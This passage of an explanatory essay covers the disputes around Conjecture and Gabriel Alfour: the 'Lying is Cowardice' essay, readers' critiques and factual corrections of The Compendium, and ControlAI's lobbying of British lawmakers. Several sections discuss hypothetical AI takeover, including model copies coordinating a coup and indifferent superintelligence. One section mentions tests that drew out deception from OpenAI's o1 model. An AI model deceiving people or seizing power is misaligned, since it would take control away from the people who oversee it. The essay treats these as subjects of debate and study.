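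Finally, Conjecture argued that a disagreement over strategy was turning into an attack on its reputation. It had criticised EA's part in funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, and believed that ARC's tests of the model had helped to make the release look safe. It also thought that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it. Omega replied that they shared much of this. They had called OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world", found Conjecture's view of ARC reasonable, and said that none of it had influenced their critique. It would be odd for them to punish Conjecture for opinions they largely shared. Conjecture's argument is stronger against Omega's job advice, which ranked the alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic above Conjecture, because whether a worried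 researcher should join such a team was the strategic question on which the two sides disagreed.

### *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*

On 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit, Leahy and Alfour made this dispute public in an essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Alfour signed it as "Gabe", so he is more directly responsible for it than for the letter.

The essay is about people who privately think AGI development should stop but consider a stop politically impossible, so they publicly support something more modest and keep quiet about the stop in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably gives people false beliefs, whatever the speaker intends. When the speaker also hopes to gain influence, they call it lying for personal gain. As an example of the practical harm this silence does, they say they had often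 been told that they were a minority and that most of the safety community disagreed with stopping all AGI progress now. They also argue that the people who say they are trapped by the range of respectable opinion are the ones who set it. They admit that an honest person is worse off at first, but argue that lies have more side effects than the liar expects, that junior people copy their leaders, and that the risk of extinction had become acceptable to talk about.

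Their main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer's commitment to add safeguards when its models reach set capability levels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's RSP to present a moratorium as an extreme position, and ARC had called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground". The essay singled out Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea. It described his silence as "the loudest silence" and said companies were using his policies to make continued scaling look safe.

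Within a day Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and linked to a post from the week before, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). In it he wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately" until developers were better prepared. He thought a global, enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs, but that it would be costly and was unlikely without clearer evidence of danger. Very good RSPs, backed by regulation and international coordination, might cut the risk tenfold, he thought. He conceded that "responsible" might be the wrong word for companies that still left a 1% risk of extinction. Leahy and Alfour had written that anyone could easily prove them wrong by stating such a view publicly, and Christiano had done so. Three days after the essay, Holden Karnofsky (2023)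 gave his own thoughts on a pause in *We're Not Ready*, because a number of people had told him it would help. He had spent months promoting RSPs, so the request may have had nothing to do with the essay, but it shows that others also wanted these views on record.

### Objections to the essay

On the EA Forum, a commenter named Daniel objected that most people do not call silence a lie. Some might call it a "lie by omission", but whether that is as bad as stating a falsehood is debatable. He thought that Leahy and Alfour, by calling it lying, forced their opponents to defend themselves against a loaded term. He also denied that supporting a second-best policy is dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and deceives nobody unless they misstate their preference elsewhere. Another commenter, Alex, complained that readers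 were discussing style to avoid the substance.

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* assumes that many supporters of RSPs privately see more than a 10% chance that everyone dies unless AGI development stops. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, who was friendly with many of the people it criticized, disputed this, saying that a lot of them expect measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. People who believe that can recommend RSPs without hiding anything. Another reader, who agreed with much of the essay, found the phrase "for personal gain" silly, because it would cover anything a person does to bring about a good future for everyone.

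The essay described a real practice. One commenter had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, and believed that many of them talked to officials about AI-designed bioweapons while worrying more about AI taking control. The commenter did not call this lying but found it troubling. Habryka also cited Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. When a senator asked Matheny at a hearing how much risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter, he said "I don't know" and moved on to regulation. Habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Matheny is a better example than Christiano because the senator had asked him the question directly.

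### Alfour's answer

Alfour replied to the critics in a follow-up post that he wrote alone. He defined a lie as "anti-information", a message that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The definition covers omission, misdirection and accidents. He allowed that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, and that people may lie to protect their private lives. By "liar" he meant a person with a predictable pattern of lying, often someone who avoids thinking clearly or repeats what a group has taught them. He wanted people to penalize liars in some way without excommunicating them, and demanded much higher standards where human extinction is at stake.

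One reader asked Alfour to name his five most controversial political opinions, arguing that omitting them would be a lie. His exceptions for private life and his emphasis on grave matters partly answer this. Another reader asked who should do the predicting. If it is the speaker, nobody can lie by accident, and if it is the listener, the listener would discount the message. Alfour's definition needs an informed outsider, and people will disagree about what that outsider would predict.

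The new definition makes Alfour's use of the word consistent, but it weakens the essay, whose moral force came from the word's ordinary meaning. If people can lie by accident, or by sincerely repeating what their colleagues think, calling them liars does not show that they are cowards or out for personal gain. Alfour did not discuss the minimum wage example, but his definition suggests that the campaigner for $15 is honest if the preference for $20 is on record, and misleading if voters come away thinking $15 is the ideal. Daniel could accept most of that. They would still disagree about whether people must volunteer the preference before anyone asks, and for extinction risk Alfour has a reasonable case that advisers to governments should. He did not answer the factual objection about what supporters of RSPs believe, or defend the charge of personal gain.

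### The charge against Alfour himself

Habryka responded to the essay by saying that Leahy and Alfour were among the people he trusted least, for much the same faults they criticized in others. His April email gave an example involving Alfour. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, wrote a LessWrong post about misconceptions of his employer, which drew some harsh comments. According to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Alfour tried hard to get the site to delete critical comments, arguing that public criticism of OpenAI made diplomatic relationships harder. When another member of the LessWrong team refused, Alfour took the request to habryka.

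OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture, but she too was disappointed by the essay. She agreed that people who hide their beliefs make honesty harder for others, but disliked the language of lying and cowardice. In her experience, Conjecture often left out information knowing that this would mislead, and was adversarial partly because people reveal more of what they think when they are on the defensive. She said the company gave her plenty of opportunity to raise these concerns before she left, but never resolved them.

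Alfour answered in a second public dialogue with habryka, *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, where they discussed the request again. Alfour said people may run their own spaces as they like, but should not invite guests and then allow treatment that would have kept them away. He had mostly wanted insults removed, and LessWrong already let some authors moderate the comments on their own posts. Habryka then quoted the comments. One said Hilton seemed to confuse paying lip service to a goal with pursuing it, and another rewrote his post as a defence of the tobacco company Philip Morris. Habryka considered these substantial criticism, and said Hilton himself had not wanted them removed. Alfour conceded that he had misread the site's norms, because he had thought it tolerated snark only when the target was OpenAI. He also said he would have preferred habryka to raise the matter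 with him in public rather than by email to a third person.

Alfour's explanation is plausible, and asking a moderator to remove comments is not a lie, even by his own broad definition. But he did not address the diplomatic motive that habryka reported. If habryka's account is right, Alfour asked others in 2022 to soften their public criticism of an AGI company for the sake of influence with it, which is close to what he and Leahy condemned a year later.

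## The charge of alarmism and the objections to The Compendium

Omega also saw "a reasonable risk" that Conjecture's outreach to policymakers and the media was alarmist and would make warnings about human extinction less credible. They cited Leahy, who had called AGI "god-like" in interviews with CNN and the start-up news site Sifted, and doubted that this wording helped. They made the point tentatively, welcomed greater public awareness in general, and named no official or journalist whom Leahy had put off.

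Some readers on the EA Forum defended the outreach. One thought Conjecture deserved credit for publicly calling for a stop to frontier AI development, and one comment suggested that raising the alarm might be the right response to an alarming situation. A sceptic cited the unilateralist's curse: when several people can each act alone, the one who most overrates the benefits tends to decide for everyone. Someone replied that silence is hardly safer if, by default, everyone dies within a few years. Another commenter thought the leading AI companies had a better than 50% chance of solving alignment in time, and that people in EA had greatly overestimated the danger.

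These readers disagreed about the outreach largely because they disagreed about the risk. A warning is alarmist if it goes beyond the evidence, so the charge depends on how good the argument for extinction risk is. Leahy and Alfour published their version of that argument in late 2024.

### The argument and its weakest step

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote *The Compendium* for people with no knowledge of AI. They argue that AI progress comes from brute force, so money and computing power limit it more than new ideas do. Because nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, they rely on AI's record, in which it keeps passing human benchmarks. In their view, once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research, and will quickly improve to superintelligence and then to a level they compare to a god. They expect such systems to reshape the world with indifference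 to us, just as humans have wiped out many species without hating them. They argue that preventing this would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and perhaps trillions of dollars, and they suspect there is too little time. They conclude that humanity must oppose the race to AGI and build global institutions to govern the technology.

The Compendium asked readers to say where its argument lost them. On LessWrong, several named the step from powerful AI to human extinction. One wrote that this step rested on a metaphor, and that the metaphor also supports the opposite conclusion, since people have built zoos and nature reserves and are now trying to bring back the mammoth. Another found no detailed argument beyond the comparison with a smarter species, and asked the authors to admit this in their summary. A third accepted that a powerful, indifferent AI would do great harm, but asked why it would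 be indifferent. This commenter said that current chatbots understand a good deal about human values and usually act on them, and asked why a small flaw in their values should become fatal as they grow more powerful.

The Compendium's argument has a serious gap. Its comparison with other species shows that a stronger species can destroy weaker ones without malice, but how likely that is depends on what the stronger one wants. The Compendium explains at length why alignment is hard. But an imperfectly aligned AI might still care about people to some extent, and The Compendium does not show why that would be too little to protect them.

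The third reader offered an argument the authors could have used, close to janus's idea of simulators. A language model can play the rogue AIs of science fiction, among other characters, and developers then train it not to play the bad ones. A malicious prompt, or a situation that resembles a rogue AI story, might make it play one again.

Readers also disagreed about current safety training. The Compendium calls it "whack-a-mole", arguing that it teaches a system not to show a problem without removing the cause. One reader objected that good behaviour does carry over to new situations in practice. A researcher replied with three recent papers, including one of their own, which found that safety training in chat models transfers poorly to agents built from them. A model may refuse to explain how to do something harmful, yet do it when given the tools. Another comment pointed out that Claude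 3.5 Sonnet had still refused in 85% of cases, and the researcher agreed that some smarter models did better. The evidence therefore showed that the training generalised incompletely, which is a weaker claim than The Compendium makes.

One of the authors replied that they were working on the extinction section, which several people had found too thin, technical readers much more often than others. However, the comparison with other species remained prominent. In March 2025 Leahy and Alfour discussed their case on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode also called *The Compendium* (2025). The episode notes describe their warning about "intelligence domination", in which AI could subordinate people much as people dominate less intelligent species.

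Alfour also co-wrote a more restrained paper, *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, with Amadori, Behrens and colleagues. It sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first country or company with very advanced AI to dominate the others, another expects humanity to lose control and perhaps die out, and the third expects AI to replace much human work without transforming civilisation. The paper shows that many experts don't share Alfour's view.

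### Coups, copies and sudden jumps

A LessWrong user called Meme Machine attacked the principle behind the comparison, that powerful entities control weaker ones. Meme Machine argued that armies could overthrow their governments but mostly don't, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind the way developers can read or edit an AI's. One small person can also control a giant machine from its cockpit, and Meme Machine saw no reason why a powerful AI should lack one. Another reader replied that a coup requires coordination, and that an American general who ordered one would fail because his subordinates would report him.

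A third commenter thought the same might be true of AIs. The commenter said that people who fear "the AI" will seize power treat what may be a billion copies of a model as a single agent, and assume that laws and customs will not restrain it. The commenter expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but by lawful and fairly smooth means. People might keep up by enhancing their own minds, or stay relevant through trade and legal tradition.

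One good reply was that copies of one model can share almost the same values, and a developer can update millions of them at once, so they could coordinate much more easily than people can. Another was that trade protects people only while they have something to offer. If human labour became worthless, people would still own land and capital, but an AI might find it cheaper to take these than to buy them. Another reader added that expecting AIs to obey the rules even when breaking them works better assumes that someone has almost solved alignment.

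The coordination problem makes a sudden coup less likely, but it is weaker evidence that people would keep control. The commenter who raised it expected human influence to eventually decline a long way, and accepted that people might end up at the mercy of AIs, as stray dogs are at ours. That would be terrible, but it is not the extinction that The Compendium warns of.

The Compendium also assumes that AI will advance very quickly once it reaches the human level. It says a system about as smart as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months, and compares people checking its research to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One reader expected a more gradual process, in which smart scientists review somewhat smarter ones who must reveal their reasoning and pass tests in extreme situations. Another agreed that such a fast transition would be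 very dangerous and hoped that humanity would coordinate to stop before AI became godlike, but thought the document did little to settle whether that was feasible. If there are years between AGI and godlike AI, people can learn from failures along the way, and the case for stopping before AGI is much weaker.

### Governance and tone

Meme Machine also warned that an uncharitable reader could take the governance section for "a manifesto for world domination". That reading is unfair to the authors, who want just and mature global governance, but a ban on superintelligence would need someone to enforce it. A reader of a later essay by Alfour put the worry better, finding the arguments for doom quite solid but thinking that stopping AGI would require controls on hardware, software and possibly private life, at a time when governments already seemed too eager for such powers.

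Akash, another LessWrong user, had almost the opposite complaint. The Compendium called extinction risk from AI the most important issue in the world, then advised people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. He wanted more ambitious suggestions for people willing to devote their careers to the problem. One author replied that they had planned a section on how the small steps added up to preventing extinction, but cut it because they could not finish it in time. The author promised bigger projects in a second version.

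Other readers objected to the style. The prologue refers to "machines of hateful competition" and warns that evil triumphs if good people do nothing. One reader thought this implied that AI developers were trying to cause harm, and suggested replacing "hateful" with "indifferent". That would also have fitted the argument better, since The Compendium says elsewhere that the danger does not come from malice. An author replied that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice" and that they would reconsider it if it turned people away.

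Another reader said that ordinary people find it crazy that an AGI would kill everyone, and asked the authors to acknowledge this early on. An author said they would consider it, but thought such hedging made writers sound more uncertain and defensive than they wanted to. But the reader hadn't asked them to express doubt, and they could admit that the claim sounds strange while still being sure of it.

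Most of these replies are on behalf of the authors as a group, and it is unclear whether Alfour wrote any of them. The critics were mainly forum users who already knew the field. No newspaper or academic critic appears to have called *The Compendium* alarmist.

### Errors of fact

Readers found several mistakes in The Compendium, the largest about electricity. The Compendium said that data centres training modern AI use up to as much electricity in a year as 1,000 average American households. An average household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.23 kilowatts on average. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, such as xAI's in Memphis, draws about 150 megawatts, as much as about 122,000 households.

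The Compendium probably confused power with energy. Power is the rate at which a data centre uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. The commenter who found the mistake estimated that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 41 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 3,800 households use in a year. For the original GPT-4, a calculation that counts only the chips gives between 900 and 1,700 households, which may be where The Compendium's number came from. But the passage was about what might stop AI from growing, and power is the relevant limit because a data centre needs enough of it at every moment. The figure made this obstacle look far smaller than it was. An author promised to check the calculation and correct it if necessary.

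Another comparison in The Compendium exaggerated how fast training had become cheaper. It compared the $43,000 cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with $20 in 2024, but the first figure was for the version with 1.5 billion parameters and the second for one with 124 million. The reader who noticed said the larger version would now cost about $250. By that estimate, the cost had fallen about 170-fold, rather than the more than 2,000-fold implied by the comparison. An author agreed that they had mixed up the sizes and promised a correction.

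The Compendium also repeated an estimate by the investor Paul Graham that training had become 100 times cheaper in each of the previous two years. A reader doubted this, because it implied that if GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, a developer could train it for $10,000 by March 2025. The doubt was justified, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its low costs, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost more than $5 million.

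Two further complaints were that The Compendium was unfair to other people. The Compendium gave the reaction to OpenAI's o1 as an example of people explaining away dangerous capabilities, because critics had questioned reports that the model was deceptive. A commenter objected that the critics had a good reason. The testers had wanted to know whether o1 could deceive people and had set up the situation to bring deception out, so the result did not show that o1 would deceive anyone of its own accord. The commenter named the wrong testers, METR instead of Apollo Research, but was right about the purpose of the test. An author replied that they would reread the sources and probably change the wording, and that a handful of people had raised the same point.

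The other complaint was about *The Compendium*'s claim that Anthropic contradicted its own stated views by releasing a state-of-the-art Claude model. *The Compendium* quotes Anthropic's statement that it does not generally publish "this kind of work" because it does not want to speed up AI progress. As a reader pointed out, the sentence in context is about publishing research. Anthropic goes on to say that it held back the first Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap to other public models was smaller. Releasing a model that leads the field arguably still goes against the spirit of this, but the shortened quotation does not show that, and it would count as a lie by Alfour's own broad definition. This complaint does not seem to have been answered.

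None of the mistakes undermines the main argument. They matter because the intended readers know little about AI and cannot easily spot them. It is unclear whether the authors made the corrections they promised, but the tone did not soften. In March 2026 the front page still warned of "ideologically motivated companies", and Leahy and colleagues wrote there that if AIs outsmart humanity, "it would be game over".

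### Alfour's own case

In a July 2025 interview with Clearer Thinking, Alfour made a different argument, that technology is advancing faster than institutions. He said a society with good enough institutions would be excited to learn how to build a nuclear weapon for a thousand dollars, because it could use the explosions to reshape land or change the weather, whereas ours would be terrified. He said we still rely on constitutions about 250 years old, written for people who travelled by horse. He suggested laws that expire unless someone renews them and trying out policies in single cities or states first, but said that designing the institutions themselves was above his pay grade.

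This argument avoids the main objection to *The Compendium*, because it doesn't depend on AI being indifferent to people, or even having goals. It gives a reason to slow down dangerous technologies and improve governments, but it doesn't show that superintelligence in particular would kill everyone.

On 21 February 2026 Alfour answered the charge of alarmism more directly, in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*. He says he originated ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, under which its staff brief lawmakers on extinction risk and ask them to take a public position. Policy experts had warned him against raising extinction or superintelligence with politicians, and he says they were wrong. In little more than a year ControlAI had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. In his experience persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers already want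 everyone to stay alive and most have never heard of the problem. He uses "spectre" to mean a tendency in AI safety to keep finding respectable projects, such as testing models or interpretability research, that let people avoid talking plainly about extinction.

A commenter named David was not impressed by the numbers, as he counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing about AI or only comments on matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Lake's speech had drawn heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, the sort of work that Alfour was dismissing. David thought Alfour needed much better evidence before accusing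 people in other organisations of avoiding the truth.

Alfour answered that the essay was not an impact report, and that he only wanted to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to. That reply is partly fair, but he also claimed in the essay that the alternatives to his plan don't work, and he gave no evidence for that. He then accused David of errors in "basic reading comprehension", said he had been "triggered", and suggested that the point would be lost on anyone who did not value honesty for its own sake. Another reader told Alfour that he seemed to have forgotten that his critics were his allies. In this exchange, Alfour himself showed the defensiveness that Omega had complained of in Conjecture's leaders.

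Habryka also objected to an older ControlAI campaign that called for action against deepfakes. He thought it exaggerated the problem, and guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith to slow down AI. Alfour replied that deepfakes make fraud easier and put people into pornography without their consent. In the interview seven months earlier, he had compared deepfakes to fentanyl and said they should be illegal, which supports his sincerity. But he writes in the essay that ControlAI began with short campaigns like this one to get its funding going, so the choice of subject was partly tactical.

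### What the lawmakers signed

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reported that the number of supporters had since grown, with 125 lawmakers signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. About three staff had done most of the work, and nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Both writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which supplied much of the data and commented on a draft.

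They compared the campaign with eight others and placed it at or near the top for speed. It gained about 70 Westminster supporters a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. It did less well when only MPs were counted. The People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained the support of 87 MPs in about twelve months, roughly twice as many as ControlAI did in sixteen. However, the People's Pledge had rich and well-connected backers and a popular cause.

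The statement's wording limits what the signatures show. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Its signatories ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it has already promised. A lawmaker can sign all of this without believing that extinction is likely or that AGI development should stop. One reader of Alfour's essay similarly distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of public commitments, each harder than the last.

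There has been some movement in that direction. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. lgonza also counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI's support was mostly among backbenchers, who do not decide government policy.

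The campaign is good evidence against the part of the 2023 charge that says talk of extinction destroys a speaker's credibility, since about half of the unconvinced politicians signed after hearing it. But nobody counted those who declined a meeting because the subject sounded absurd. The result also does not vindicate Leahy's "god-like" wording, because Alfour most often shows lawmakers a short statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. The signatures show that lawmakers will listen to the warning, but lawmakers have no special knowledge of how dangerous superintelligence would be. Whether the warning is exaggerated still depends on the argument that readers of *The Compendium* found incomplete.
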